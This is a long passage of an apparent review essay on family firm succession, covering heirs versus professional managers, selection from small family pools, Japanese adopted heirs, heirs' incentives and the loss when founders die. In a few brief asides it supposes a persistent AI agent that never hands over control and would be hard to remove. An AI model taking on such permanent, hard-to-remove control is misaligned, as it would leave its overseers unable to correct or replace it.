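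Differences between kinds of relative could also help to reconcile the Finnish findings with the simple Danish comparison. In just over half of the Danish family successions, the new leader was not the departing leader's child, so other relatives may have produced much of the 1.4-point gap. They cannot explain the larger Danish estimate, a loss of 9 points. That estimate is based on whether the departing leader's first-born was a son, which affects only how often a child takes over, so it measures the loss under children. The Danish and Finnish findings on child successors therefore conflict.

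### Whether a preference for sons spoils the Danish method

Domnisoru and Miller also criticise the method itself. In Finland, having a first-born daughter raises the number of children a person goes on to have by 1.25 per cent among people who have always been employees and 2.55 per cent among the self-employed. The increase is greatest in male-dominated trades. One reason may be that some owners keep having children until they have a son who can take over. If so, the sex of the first child affects family size and how each child is raised, as well as the choice of successor. The method's main assumption would then fail if family size or upbringing affects profits.

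The family-size part of this criticism carries little weight in Denmark. An increase as large as the one among Finland's self-employed would be about 0.06 of a child per family. Danish leaders averaged 2.24 children if the eldest was a son and 2.23 if the eldest was a daughter, and the sample is large enough to rule out a difference as large as Finland's. Earlier research that Domnisoru and Miller cite also found a preference for sons in Finland but no clear one in Denmark, Norway or Sweden.

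A more serious concern is that families may start preparing for a son's succession years in advance. Finnish sons are more likely than their sisters to study their father's field and work in his firm, and they more often own shares and sit on the board well before the hand-off. Domnisoru and Miller cite Japanese research in which family firms with a potential family successor grew more and invested more in efficiency. If Danish owners did the same, profits would have been unusually high just before the hand-off in families with a first-born son, which would exaggerate the drop afterwards. The Danish accounts show no sign of this. At the hand-off, firms earned 6.6 per cent if the leader's eldest child was a son and 6.9 per cent if she was a daughter.

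### Other countries and other alternatives

Results from elsewhere in Scandinavia are mixed. Domnisoru and Miller cite a 2025 Norwegian study by Kustec and co-authors that found losses under family successors, mostly among sons who had never worked outside the family firm. They also cite a 2016 Swedish study by Bach that used the sex of the departing leader's children much as the Danish study did and found no loss. Sweden and Denmark have similar laws, taxes and attitudes to women in work, so the difference in results is hard to attribute to national culture. When estimates are as imprecise as the Danish ones, two studies of the same effect could easily differ this much.

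Barroso and colleagues found that profitability rose in their worldwide sample after relatives replaced hired managers, which seems to contradict the American result more directly. But the roughly 150 heirs were taking the job back from an outsider, perhaps because the outsider had done poorly, and a firm recovering from a bad spell would improve under many leaders. The worldwide data therefore don't show what a firm gives up when a founder chooses an heir over a hired manager.

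Studies probably differ partly because some firms can hire better outside managers than others. A large American company can choose among hundreds of experienced executives, so promoting the founder's son means passing over strong candidates. A Finnish family-owned firm in Domnisoru and Miller's data has about ten employees, and few experienced managers may want to run it. Domnisoru and Miller cite a model of American listed companies by Hamilton and co-authors (2023), in which a ban on hiring relatives would lower profits. Where outside talent is scarce, relatives add candidates, so the firm can be pickier about outsiders. The smaller Danish loss in industries where relatives often take over fits this explanation.

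The smallest firms may have no successor at all if a child doesn't take over. Domnisoru and Miller note that owners without a successor may have to close the business or sell it in a hurry. Comparisons of heirs with professional managers leave these firms out because they include a company only if somebody took over. They count a shop that a son runs at a modest profit against heirs, but omit a shop that closed because the owner's children had moved away.

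## Selection from a small family pool

A family that wants to keep control must choose its next leader from a few people, while a board that looks outside can consider hundreds. If a leader's ability affects results, the narrower choice should hurt the firm's performance. The size of this effect depends on how closely children resemble their parents and on how well a board can judge candidates before appointing one.

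### Why an exceptional founder's child is less exceptional

Ability regresses to the mean from one generation to the next. A founder's child takes after both parents, grows up in different circumstances, and may inherit only some of the founder's rare combination of traits. For the same reason, the children of very tall parents tend to be tall, but a little shorter than their parents.

In an example with assumed numbers, the founder's ability is 3 standard deviations above average, a level that about one person in 740 reaches. The correlation between a parent's ability and a child's is 0.4, where 0 means no resemblance and 1 a perfect match. The founder's only child then has an expected ability of 0.4 times 3, or 1.2 standard deviations above average. That is higher than about 88 per cent of people but far below the founder.

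A family with three children can appoint the most able. The children's abilities vary around +1.2, and the best of the three has an expected ability of nearly +2.0 if their abilities vary independently, or about +1.8 if siblings' abilities have a correlation of 0.5. The best of 100 outsiders, drawn at random from the whole population, has an expected ability of about +2.5.

These figures assume that the board knows exactly how able each candidate is. Suppose instead that its accuracy, the correlation between perceived and actual ability, is only 0.5. The outsider who looks best is then likely to be overrated, and only half of that person's apparent lead over the average is real. The only child's expected ability stays the same, because it depends on the founder's ability, not the board's opinion.

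| Candidate | Expected ability, perfect judgement | Expected ability, accuracy of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Only child | +1.20 | +1.20 |
| Best of three children | +1.98 | +1.56 |
| Best of 100 outsiders | +2.51 | +1.25 |

The outsider's lead over the only child falls from 1.3 to almost nothing, and a family with three children now does better than the outside search. Interviewing 1,000 outsiders instead of 100 would raise the chosen candidate's expected ability only to about +1.6. Keeping the original 100 but raising the accuracy of the board's judgement to 0.8 would raise it to +2.0.

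The outsider's lead disappears only because the example draws outsiders from the whole population. A large company recruits from people who have already run a division or a smaller firm. If its 100 candidates average +1 and vary as much as everyone else, the one who looks best has an expected ability of +2.25 even with an accuracy of 0.5, well above the founder's child. Boards can probably also judge experienced executives more accurately than that. The original example is closer to the situation of the small Finnish firms.

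In every version of the example, the successor is less able than the founder. Even with perfect judgement, the best of 100 outsiders is half a standard deviation below the founder, and with an accuracy of 0.5 the gap is 1.75 standard deviations. A persistent AI agent would avoid this loss.

### A better manager who may take from the owners

Even if the owners know that an outsider would run the firm better, they may have good reason to appoint an heir. *Family Firms* (Burkart, Panunzi and Shleifer, 2003) models a founder who owns the whole company and is ready to step down. The founder can sell the shares to the public and leave a professional in charge, hire a professional but keep a large block of shares to monitor him, or leave management to the family. In the model, the professional always produces more revenue than the heir, even after allowing for what he must earn to take the job.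 But whoever manages the firm can divert part of its revenue, for example through inflated expenses or cheap sales to a company he owns.

The law limits the share of revenue that a manager can divert. A large shareholder can reduce that share further by monitoring the manager, but closer monitoring costs more. The family also gets what economists call an amenity value from staying in charge, such as the pleasure of seeing a child run the company that bears its name, at no cost to outside shareholders.

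In an invented example of how the legal ceiling affects the choice, a firm would earn 100 under the founder's daughter and 120 under a professional. The family can spend 5 on monitoring, which halves what the professional would otherwise take.

- If the law lets him divert 40 per cent, he can take 48. Monitoring cuts this to 24, leaving the family 91, so it does better with the daughter.
- If the ceiling is 20 per cent, he can take 24. Monitoring cuts this to 12, leaving the family 103, so it hires him and keeps watch.
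- If the ceiling is 3 per cent, he can take less than 4, and monitoring would cost more than it saves. The family hires him and has no need to keep a large shareholding.

With an amenity value of 5, the second case would change, because the daughter would be worth 105 to the family and the professional 103. Burkart and colleagues find the same three outcomes under weak, moderate and very good legal protection. They also predict that ownership will be more concentrated in countries that protect investors poorly, and cite cross-country evidence that agrees.

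The model assumes that the professional is the better manager, so it is not evidence that heirs do worse. It does show that keeping an heir need not be a mistake, even if profits are lower. In a country with weak courts, a family that replaced its heir with a professional might raise the firm's revenue and still end up poorer. *Family Firms and Contractual Institutions* (2019) mentions this as one possible reason why so many firms have family managers despite the evidence that they perform poorly. The argument applies least to large American companies, whose shareholders have strong legal protection. If such a company appoints a weak heir, amenity value or poor judgement is a more likely reason.

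### Choosing among the children or following a rule

In the example, a family that compares all three children gets a leader at about +2.0, and one that always appoints the eldest gets a leader at +1.2. If the size of the pool matters, families that choose successors by birth order should do worse than families that compare candidates.

Bloom and Van Reenen (2007), in *Measuring and Explaining Management Practices across Firms and Countries*, surveyed 732 medium-sized manufacturers in the United States, Britain, France and Germany. They scored each firm from 1 to 5 on 18 practices, such as tracking performance, setting targets and rewarding staff. To check the scores, they had different interviewers question different managers at some of the same firms, and the two sets of scores agreed closely. Firms with higher scores were more productive, more profitable and more likely to survive.

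Family firms that chose their chief executive from among all family members were no worse managed than other firms, but those that passed control to the eldest son (primogeniture) were very badly managed. Family firms with a hired chief executive had slightly better management scores than average. Together, primogeniture and weak competition accounted for about half of the unusually large group of very badly managed firms, and for more than half of the difference in average scores between the United States and France.

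A small pool would produce this pattern, but Bloom and Van Reenen point out that an eldest son who knows from childhood that he will inherit the firm may also put less into his education. They call this the Carnegie effect, after the industrialist Andrew Carnegie, who thought that inherited wealth deadens talent. Their survey cannot separate this effect from that of the small pool. Firms that follow primogeniture may also be old-fashioned in other ways.

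The scores also do not measure the leader's ability. Bet On It's *How Management Practices Differ Across Firms and Countries*, a blog post about their later surveys, reports that founder-run firms also score well below average. Founders' high profits and valuations therefore do not seem to come from the practices the survey scores, and a low-scoring firm may still have an able leader.

*The courage to choose! Primogeniture and leadership succession in family firms* (Calabrò, Minichilli and colleagues, 2018) found that Italian family firms were more profitable after appointing a second or later child than after appointing a first-born, particularly if the founder's generation had already handed over. The sample covers 432 firms that changed leaders between 2000 and 2012, according to Calabrò's summary, *Succession*. SDA Bocconi's *Firstborns and leadership succession in family firms* reports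 that later-born heirs also did better than leaders from outside the family, and that their advantage appeared only from the second generation on.

The size of the advantage is less certain because two accounts of it differ. In Calabrò's summary, return on assets rose by an average of 39 per cent under later-born heirs and 9 per cent under first-borns. Todesco reports for Bocconi University, in *Sacrificing the Firstborn in a Family Firm Succession Is a Good Choice*, that returns were 39 per cent higher under later-born heirs than under first-borns. Calabrò's figures are relative to the starting return, so a firm starting at 5 per cent would reach about 7.0 per cent under a later-born heir and 5.5 under a first-born, a lead of just over a quarter.

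This result can appear even if birth order has no effect on ability. Suppose that, of 100 families with three children, 50 always appoint the eldest and 50 appoint the ablest. The ablest child is the eldest in about 17 of the second 50 families, so the other 33 appoint a later-born heir. All the later-born heirs are therefore chosen on merit, while the first-born heirs include 17 chosen on merit and 50 chosen by custom. Using the numbers from the earlier example, the later-born heirs average +2.0 and the first-borns +1.4.

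Calabrò and colleagues also suggest that later-born children are more willing to break with their parents' methods, and their results fit either explanation. Families were more likely to appoint the first-born when the firm was doing badly. Regression to the mean would then make first-born heirs look better than they are, while a lasting decline would make them look worse.

The Danish and Finnish results may also conflict partly because some families compare candidates and others do not. The Danish estimate covers only families in which the son may have got the job because of birth order, while the Finnish average covers every child who took over.

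### Japanese families that recruit their heirs

Some Japanese business families enlarge the pool by bringing an able adult into the family through adoption, an arranged marriage to a daughter, or both. Of the 83,505 adoptions registered in Japan in 2004, only 1,330 were of children. Osamu Matsuda, a former bank employee, married into the Suzuki family in 1958, took its name and became president of the company twenty years later. He then chose his son-in-law over his son as his successor.

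An heir recruited in this way avoids much of the trade-off in the model by Burkart and colleagues. He comes from a wide pool, but he also becomes head of the family, so he has less reason to take from the family. In *Adoptive expectations* (2013), Mehrotra, Morck and colleagues compared such heirs with biological sons and hired managers at 1,367 Japanese listed companies between 1962 and 2000. They measured return on assets as operating profit before depreciation, divided by assets revalued to approximate market prices. The last column of the table shows the change in this return from the two years before a hand-off to the two years after it, minus the change at firms that hired a manager. These comparisons adjust for differences such as industry and past performance.

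| Leader | Average return on assets (per cent) | Hand-offs studied | Gain over hiring a manager (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founder | 7.1 | – | – |
| Adopted son or son-in-law | 5.8 | 42 | +3.0 |
| Biological son | 4.6 | 242 | +0.8 |
| Hired manager, family remains a large shareholder | 3.8 | 81 | 0 |

In the 60 other hand-offs, the family sold its shares, and returns rose by 1.2 points more than at firms that hired a manager. Adopted sons and sons-in-law beat biological sons by 2.2 points, a gap equal to about half the average return of all the companies. They were twice as likely as biological sons to have a degree from an elite university that admits students on merit, which suggests that families chose them for talent. Results were statistically indistinguishable between the 22 cases where the family had a biological son and the 20 where it had none, so the gain does not seem to depend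 on passing over a weak biological son.

The advantage is smaller outside the hand-off years. After controls for size, age, debt, industry and year, firms under adopted sons and sons-in-law earned 0.6 points more than those under biological sons. Founders' firms earned 0.3 points more than those under adopted sons and sons-in-law, a difference that could be due to chance. So a successor from a wide enough pool may match a founder's profitability. Sales still grew about 2 points a year faster under founders.

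Blind and Lottanti von Mandach (2015), in *Not a Coincidence*, doubt that adoption had much to do with these results. They traced seven successors whom Mehrotra and colleagues name as examples, and found no case in which adoption came before marriage. Four of the seven were never adopted at all. They argue that families often adopted a son-in-law because an extra child reduced inheritance tax. If they are right, the Japanese results are about arranged marriage. That matters little for the pool-size explanation, because the family has looked beyond its own sons either way. However, only a family with a daughter can use marriage. Mehrotra and colleagues also found no significant difference between adopted sons and sons-in-law who were not adopted.

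A second objection is that cause and effect may be reversed. Blind and Lottanti von Mandach suggest that prosperous firms attract better sons-in-law, and that a rich family's own sons have less need to work. Firms under adopted sons and sons-in-law had 45 per cent more assets on average than firms under biological sons. Comparing each firm before and after the succession removes the effect of lasting differences between firms, but a firm that was already improving might also find it easier to recruit a son-in-law.

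Blind and Lottanti von Mandach also criticise Mehrotra and colleagues for leaving out, without giving a reason, 117 hand-offs that took place within seven years of an earlier one. They cite research finding that chief executives' results tend to decline after a few years in office, so a successor has more room for improvement if the previous leader stayed a long time. If sons-in-law more often followed long-serving leaders, part of their gain came from the old leader's decline. The same research weakens the case for an AI agent that never hands over, if its results would also decline over time.

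Blind and Lottanti von Mandach's evidence from later years supports the pool-size explanation. They cite Takuji Saito's study of 1990 to 1998, in which investors valued firms run by sons-in-law below those run by biological sons. By then, arranged marriages had become much rarer in Japan. A daughter who marries for love does not choose her husband for his skill in running her father's company, so sons-in-law should lose their advantage, and they seem to have lost it. But Japanese companies changed in many other ways over those decades, and the later studies use different methods from those of Mehrotra and colleagues.

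### Differences that pool size does not explain

The size of the pool explains differences among heirs better than differences between heirs and hired managers. It explains why heirs whom a family has compared with other candidates do better than those who inherit by custom, and is consistent with Pérez-González's finding that profits fell only under heirs from less selective colleges.

Hired managers in Japan did worse than biological sons by some measures and no better by others. They came from a much larger pool, so they should have done better if ability were all that mattered. Mehrotra and colleagues suggest that the possibility of recruiting an heir makes sons work harder and keeps the least able ones out of the job, though the latter would still be an effect of selection.

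Performance may also depend on what leaders do after their appointment. VoxDev's *Dynastic family CEO successions lead to worse management* describes a study that used the sex of the departing leader's children to estimate the effect of appointing a relative. Management practices were 0.8 standard deviations worse than at firms that appointed someone from outside the family. The study looks at unwritten commitments to employees as an explanation, whereas researchers often blame lower skill. Even a capable leader may avoid practices that would lead to dismissals if his family has informally promised its workers secure jobs.

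Preparation may also matter. The Strategic Management Society's *When it comes to the family business, generational mentorship builds stronger CEOs* describes a study of 1,787 Italian family firms over 14 years, in which results improved more when the departing family leader had mentored the new one. Leaders may mentor successors who already show promise, so some of the extra improvement could come from selection.

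Hired managers in Japanese family firms also had less reason to plan far ahead. They stayed in office for 6.3 years on average, compared with 18.7 for biological sons and 18.4 for adopted sons and sons-in-law. An adopted son or son-in-law also took charge of a family shareholding worth about $87 million on average, while a hired manager could expect a salary and a pension.

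## Motivation of heirs and the difficulty of dismissing them

Heirs who are able to run a firm well may still run it badly. One explanation is that they want success less because they are already rich. Another is that they work less hard because nobody can remove them. If job security is the problem, outside shareholders could improve results by gaining the power to dismiss a weak heir. That power would do little to motivate an heir who has enough money and would be happy to leave.

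### Whether inherited money makes people work less

*The Carnegie conjecture* (Holtz-Eakin, Joulfaian and Rosen, 1993) tested the Carnegie effect by using tax returns to compare whether people worked before and after they inherited. A single person who inherited about $150,000 was roughly four times as likely to leave the labour force as someone who inherited less than $25,000. It found weaker evidence that large inheritances also led people who kept their jobs to work less.

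Most heirs may keep working even when people with large inheritances are four times as likely to leave the labour force as people with small ones. For example, if 5 per cent of those with small inheritances left, about 20 per cent of those with large ones would.

Joulfaian's later paper, *Inheritance and Saving*, linked estate tax records to the income tax records of heirs and again found that large inheritances lead people to stop working. But *Inheritance, bequests, and labor supply*, a review of the evidence from IZA World of Labor, points out that an inheritance can also supply the capital to start a business, and self-employed people tend to work longer hours than employees.

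These studies cover heirs in general, few of whom run the family company. An heir who becomes chief executive has not left the labour force, and the relatives least interested in work may never take the job. Inheriting a company also differs from inheriting cash, because the company's value depends on how well the heir runs it.

Suppose better management would make a company worth $1 million more. An heir who owns half the company would gain $500,000, while a hired manager with a 5 per cent stake would gain $50,000. If the heir has a fortune of $100 million and the manager has $2 million, the heir's wealth would rise by 0.5 per cent and the manager's by 2.5 per cent. If people value a gain by the percentage it adds to their wealth, the manager has five times the incentive, though he would receive a tenth of the money. If the heir's fortune were $20 million, their incentives would be equal.

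Wealth is therefore a more plausible explanation for heirs to great fortunes than for those in the Danish study, whose firms were mostly small. It also doesn't easily explain why heirs do worse than founders, because a successful founder is usually as rich just before the hand-off as the heir is just after it. If wealth alone reduced effort, founders would slow down too. The explanation fits better if the harm occurs in childhood, as Bloom and Van Reenen suggest for eldest sons.

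### Hours worked by family chief executives

Bandiera, Lemos and colleagues (2018), in *Managing the family firm*, measured effort more directly. They used diaries to count the working hours of 1,114 chief executives, and found that those from the controlling family worked 9 per cent fewer hours than professionals. Firms whose chief executives worked longer performed better, and the difference in hours accounted for 18 per cent of the performance gap between firms run by family and professional chief executives.

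Something other than hours therefore accounts for more than four-fifths of the gap. Even the 18 per cent may be too high, because a thriving firm can give its leader more to do, and ambitious people may both work longer and manage better. But hours don't measure how hard someone works. A chief executive can spend all day at the office and still put off every difficult decision, so effort in a wider sense could matter more than the 18 per cent suggests.

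Bandiera and colleagues also used differences between firms and industries, and changes in the weather, to study why family and hired chief executives work different hours. Fine weather makes time off more attractive to everyone, so it can help show which leaders are free to take it. But if a family chief executive goes home early on a sunny afternoon, his diary doesn't show whether he enjoys leisure more than a hired manager does or has no boss to stop him.

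Suppose that losing his job would cost a hired manager the equivalent of four years' pay, and that coasting would raise his chance of dismissal this year by 10 percentage points. Coasting then has an expected cost to him of 0.4 of a year's pay. It costs an heir nothing if his family has a majority of the votes. Similarly, a politician who inherits a loyal electorate may run little risk of losing office if he neglects his constituents.

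Comparisons between firms give little support to the argument that heirs perform worse because they are hard to dismiss. Villalonga and Amit found that descendant-run firms were worth about the same whether or not the family had extra votes, though heirs whose families have more votes should be harder to remove. Biological sons in Japan stayed in charge three times as long as hired managers, yet their firms earned at least as much. Security can also have benefits, and Fahlenbrach suggests that it lets founders wait longer for an investment to pay off. If security does make leaders lazy, an AI agent that never hands over control could have the same problem, since it would be at least as hard to remove.

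### Management practices after a relative takes over

The study of management practices that VoxDev describes is an early version of work by Renata Lemos and Daniela Scur. *The Ties That Bind* (Scur and Lemos, 2019) extends it to more firms. Lemos and Scur found no records outside Scandinavia that linked firms to their leaders' families, so they ran their own survey. Interviewers asked manufacturers with more than 50 employees who had owned and run the firm since it was founded, and how many sons and daughters the departing leaders had.

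They matched the answers to the World Management Survey, which scores firms on the 18 practices that Bloom and Van Reenen used. This left 920 hand-offs at 912 firms in 13 countries, mainly in Latin America and Europe. A relative took over at 732 of the firms and someone from outside the family at the other 180.

Like the Danish researchers, Scur and Lemos used the sex of the departing leader's children as an instrumental variable. Families in their sample were larger, so having any son mattered more than having a first-born son. A leader with four children is more likely to have a son than a leader with one, and large families may differ in other ways, so Scur and Lemos controlled for the number of children. Having at least one son raised the chance of a family successor by about 30 percentage points, compared with 15 for a first-born son.

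Appointing a relative lowered the management score by 0.96 standard deviations, or about 0.6 of a point on the five-point scale. Scores for operations, target-setting and staff management fell by similar amounts. The margin of error is wide, from about 0.1 to 1.8 standard deviations. In a plain comparison, heirs' firms scored only 0.23 below companies with many small shareholders. An earlier draft, *All in the family?* (Lemos and Scur, 2016), covered 818 hand-offs and estimated a drop of 0.81, against 0.37 in the plain comparison. The two estimates are further apart in the later version, which has a larger sample.

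The larger estimate depends on only about 75 of the 912 firms, those whose departing leader had no son, because it compares them with all the others. Among departing leaders, 95 per cent of those followed by a relative had a son, as did 79 per cent of the rest. When Scur and Lemos used the sex of the eldest child instead, the estimated drop was 0.53 and could have been due to chance.

The method would be undermined if families had kept having children until they had a boy. This seems unlikely, because leaders with a first-born son had about as many children as leaders with a first-born daughter. A smaller group of firms had management scores from before and after the founder left. Firms that stayed in the family and firms that passed out of it had similar scores under their founders. Scores then rose in both groups, but by more than twice as much at firms that passed out of the family. As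 in the American and Danish profit data, heirs seem to have missed an improvement more than they caused a decline.

The lower management scores probably cost the firms money. Scur and Lemos estimate that a drop of this size would reduce productivity by about 10 per cent. In a wider sample of over 6,000 firms, heirs' firms had about 8 per cent lower sales than similar firms, and controlling for management scores halved the gap. These are correlations, but Scur and Lemos also cite an experiment in India in which consultants introduced such management practices at family firms, and productivity rose by 17 per cent in the first year.

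These scores are relevant only to the gap between heirs and professional managers, because founders score no better than heirs. After adjustment for size, age and industry, founder-run firms in the full World Management Survey scored 0.33 standard deviations below companies with many small shareholders, and heirs' firms scored 0.27 below.

### Promises to employees

If better practices pay, why don't heirs adopt them? Scur and Lemos first tested whether heirs lack skill or don't realize how badly the firm is doing. They measured skill by whether the manager had a college degree, and awareness by how well managed the manager thought the firm was. Both were related to better practices, but neither explained much of the gap.

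One explanation is that the family has made unwritten promises to its workers. In a model of this idea, some workers do their best only when someone is checking, and others never do. With formal management practices, the chief executive can see who is slacking, but the practices cost money and are worth having only if the chief executive then disciplines people. Any leader who does so may face trouble from a union, but an heir also damages the family's reputation, because employees believed their jobs were safe.

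The loss from breaking the family's promises has to be large to stop an heir from monitoring staff, as an invented example shows. Monitoring would add 50 to a firm's profit, but it costs whoever runs the firm 10 to set up and another 3 to discipline staff. A hired manager who receives 30 per cent of the profit, the share Scur and Lemos use to illustrate their model, gets 15 of the extra 50. He comes out 2 ahead, so he adopts monitoring. An heir who keeps the whole profit comes out 37 ahead, so he will refuse only if he would lose more than 37, almost three-quarters of the extra profit, by breaking the family's promises. The threshold would be lower for an heir who shares the profit with siblings.

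The heir in this model is as able as the hired manager and isn't lazy. He gives up profit to keep something he values more, which is a sensible choice.

To test the idea, Scur and Lemos looked at whether the firm bears the chief executive's surname, on the assumption that a family has more to lose when the firm carries its name. Among heirs' firms, those with the name had weaker practices, especially in managing staff. A difference this large in the overall score would arise by chance about one time in fifteen if the name did not matter. Brazilian employment records show a similar pattern. Family firms without the family's name raised their dismissal rate after the 2009 recession, while the rate at those with it hardly changed. Firms in more unionized industries also managed staff less formally, whoever ran them.

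Scur and Lemos don't claim that these patterns prove cause and effect. A firm that still bears the family's name may be more traditional, and its heirs may be attached to old methods for reasons unrelated to their workers. Research cited on VoxDev suggests that concern for reputation makes founders perform better. If so, the family name has opposite effects in the first and second generations, and the model would need to account for the difference.

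### Reasons to expect more from heirs

Some researchers expect heirs to be better stewards of a firm than hired managers, because heirs plan for the long term, care about the family's name and have the trust of workers and customers. A founder who wants to leave the firm to his children may also plan further ahead.

The evidence that heirs plan further ahead is thin. *Family Firms and Contractual Institutions* cites histories of the American media industry to support the idea that families take a longer view than other investors. But that idea concerns owners, and a family can keep its shares while a professional runs the business. Pérez-González's figures on research spending also showed no sign that American heirs planned further ahead.

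There is better evidence that families feel strongly about their firms. In *The Bind that Ties*, Gomez-Mejia, Cruz and colleagues (2011) review research on how family firms make decisions. They argue that the owners' emotional stake in the business, which they call socioemotional wealth, explains much of what sets these firms apart. This attachment could make an heir work harder, but it could also stop him from closing a failing plant or dismissing an old employee, as the Brazilian records suggest.

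The strongest argument for heirs concerns trust. *Family businesses and labor relations* (Belot, 2025) reviews studies of how family firms treat their staff. Most find that these firms pay less on average, especially at the top, but are less likely to lay people off. Their employees are also more satisfied, miss fewer days of work and strike less often. This fits Sraer and Thesmar's findings for heirs in France, and is hard to reconcile with a model in which able workers slack unless watched. However, Belot compares family firms with other firms, so founders may be responsible for some of the goodwill.

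Family ownership does not guarantee good treatment of employees either. Sousa (2026) reports in *Do Family Businesses Offer Better Working Conditions?* that employees' well-being in Brazilian firms seems to depend more on the family's role in running the company than on family ownership.

### Low effort and low ability

These data don't cleanly separate heirs who can't manage well from heirs who don't try. Pérez-González's college ratings could reflect either ability or effort. Lemos and Scur's measure of skill, a college degree, is also weak. A degree is a poor guide to whether someone can run a factory, and it may not even be the heir's, because the World Management Survey usually interviews the plant manager. The finding that degrees explain little of the gap therefore doesn't rule out low ability.

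Working hours are the only separate measure of effort, and they account for less than a fifth of the performance gap between family and professional chief executives. The rest could come from lower ability, promises to workers, or effort that a diary does not record. Even the share explained by hours may not all reflect motivation, because family leaders' shorter hours may partly be a sign of poor management, such as a failure to spot problems that need attention.

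A better test would follow the same heir as his incentives changed, for instance when his family sold enough shares to lose its majority. His ability would be the same before and after the sale, so a rise in his hours or in the firm's profits would point to effort. But a family might sell because the firm was already in trouble, so researchers would need sales made for unrelated reasons, such as to pay an inheritance tax bill.

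Even that test would miss the effects of poor motivation earlier in the heir's life. Someone who expected to inherit the firm and neglected his studies at 15 may work as hard as he can at 45 and still manage it badly, because he didn't develop the ability when he was young. Changing his incentives would not quickly fix that.

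## Loss of the founder's knowledge and relationships

A firm can suffer when its founder leaves, even if the successor is able and hardworking. Much of what a founder knows is tacit knowledge, which its holder cannot fully write down or teach by instruction. The owner of a furniture business may be able to tell from one phone call whether a new customer will pay on time, but not be able to explain how she knows. Her son can read every file in the office and still give credit to customers who pay late.

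Founders also have relationships that are hard to pass on. A timber supplier lets a founder pay after 60 days because she has never been late, and the bank renews her loan because its manager has dealt with her for 20 years. She may know which official to call when a permit doesn't arrive. Her staff would accept a pay freeze from her because she hired them, but perhaps not from her son. He can earn the same trust in time, but some customers and lenders will leave before he does.

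Researchers can't observe tacit knowledge directly, so they study firms whose leader suddenly dies or falls ill. These firms lose the leader's working hours along with the knowledge and contacts, so the studies measure the value of everything the leader brought to the firm.

### Founders who die while the firm is young

Becker and Hvide (2015), in *Do Entrepreneurs Matter?*, contrast two views of what a founder is worth. In standard economic models, the founder is an input like any other and somebody else can run the firm once it exists, so a firm that loses its founder should recover after it finds a good manager. According to critical resource theory, the founder hires people and buys equipment to suit his own ideas and skills, so everything else in the firm is worth less without him and the loss should last.

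Becker and Hvide tested this on Norwegian companies that started between 1999 and 2007, had at least one employee in their first year, and had a founder who owned more than half the shares. In 205 of these 16,127 firms, the founder died by the end of 2010. The founders who died were older than the rest, so they paired each of the 205 firms with one that started in the same year and whose founder had a similar predicted risk of dying. They then compared the two groups for up to five years before and after the death.

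In the firms that lost their founder, sales fell by about 51 per cent and assets by about 59 per cent relative to the matched firms, counting closed firms as having zero sales and assets. These firms were 13 percentage points less likely to be in business one or two years later, and 14 points less likely after three to five years. Becker and Hvide had expected some recovery, but found none. About 20 per cent of these firms went bankrupt before 2010, against 10 per cent of the matched firms, so relatives choosing to wind up a business they didn't want cannot explain all the closures.

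Sales also fell by more than employment, so sales per employee declined. Critical resource theory predicts this, because staff the founder chose to work with him would be less productive without him. Firms may also have been slow to dismiss staff when orders fell.

Becker and Hvide compared the deaths of 142 chief executives who had founded their firms with the deaths of 114 who had not. The founders' deaths did much more harm to their firms. The deaths of 346 minority owners had little or no effect, even when the owners worked in the firm. Most of the damage came from the deaths of founders who worked in their firms, which suggests that the firms lost something the founders used every day, not just an investor.

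Part of what these firms lost may have been ordinary labour. The typical firm had three employees in its first year, so the death of a founder who worked there could remove a third of the workforce. Becker and Hvide found no clear loss among firms with more than eight employees, but these firms varied so much that a real effect would have been hard to detect.

*Entrepreneur Death and Startup Performance* (Becker and Hvide, 2022), the published version, covers nearly 1,500 deaths, partly because it spans more years and counts anyone who held at least 10 per cent of the shares at the start. Small startups were more likely to close after a death, while larger ones mostly survived but sold about 60 per cent less. The draft had found weaker effects once a firm was more than seven years old, but Monash Business School's account of the published paper, *Can a company survive the sudden death of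 an entrepreneur?*, reports a major setback even at firms more than eight years old. The larger sample is the better evidence, so firms seem to depend on their founders for longer than the draft suggested.

The draft also shows how operating return on assets can hide this kind of damage. A closed firm has no return to measure, so researchers must either leave it out or assume a figure. When Becker and Hvide assumed that closed firms earned the average return of about 6 per cent, the founder's death had no effect on average return. The Danish estimate that heirs lower returns by at least four percentage points compared with professionals also leaves out the effect of losing the founder.

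In the United States, startups can also lose knowledge and relationships when an early employee dies. NBER's *Assessing the Importance of Key Personnel at Startup Firms* describes a study that compared 25,000 startups that lost a founder or early employee to premature death with other startups. Employment, revenue and revenue per worker were lower after the death, and the damage lasted. The researchers attribute this to the loss of expertise, customer relationships and vision. If early employees hold some of this knowledge, a firm can keep that part when its founder retires, as long as those employees stay.

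### Lenders and customers

Medeiros Junior (2021) linked loan records from Brazil's central bank to records of founders' deaths to see how lenders reacted. After a founder died, the startup was 7 percentage points more likely to default on its debts. In another draft, Medeiros Junior estimates that the startup's credit fell by 63 per cent. Both effects came mainly from the deaths of founders who also managed the firm.

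A bank that lends less after a founder's death may be reacting to the loss of someone it trusted, or it may have correctly judged that the business is weaker. The rise in defaults suggests that the banks had good reason to be careful, so the fall in credit doesn't measure the value of personal trust. Becker and Hvide point out that a firm may also struggle to raise money while its founder is alive. If much of the firm's value would disappear with the founder, outside investors have less to claim if the firm fails.

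The Australian mobile phone chain Crazy John's did not last long after its founder's death. John Ilhan died suddenly in October 2007, and by the following year his widow had sold her 75 per cent stake to Vodafone for $150 million. Less than five years later, Vodafone announced that it would close the stores. The price shows that the business was still valuable without Ilhan, and a large phone company might have closed the chain even if he had lived.

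### Owners of established American businesses

Established firms can also lose most of their profit when their owners leave. *Capitalists in the Twenty-First Century* (Smith, Yagan and colleagues, 2019) uses American tax records that link 11 million firms to their owners. The firms are "pass-through" businesses, whose profits count as the owners' personal income for tax purposes. At the top of the income scale, these are typically medical practices, law firms, car dealers and regional distributors.

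Smith and colleagues studied owners who died before old age between 2005 and 2010 and had earned over $1 million in the year before their death. They matched each firm to similar firms whose owners had not died. Profits in the two groups moved closely together before the death, then fell by 82 per cent at the firms that had lost an owner and did not recover.

The size of this fall partly reflects how owners pay themselves. American tax rules encourage these owners to take their pay as profit, so the firm's accounts may show little cost for their work. Suppose a firm makes an annual profit of $2 million and its owner draws no salary. After the owner leaves, profit falls by 82 per cent, to $360,000. If the firm now pays a manager $500,000 a year, the salary explains that much of the $1.64 million drop, and the other $1.14 million is profit lost with the owner. Smith and colleagues do not try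 to separate these two parts. Their measure of what owners contribute includes labour, networks, reputation and the ability to extract income that others produced.

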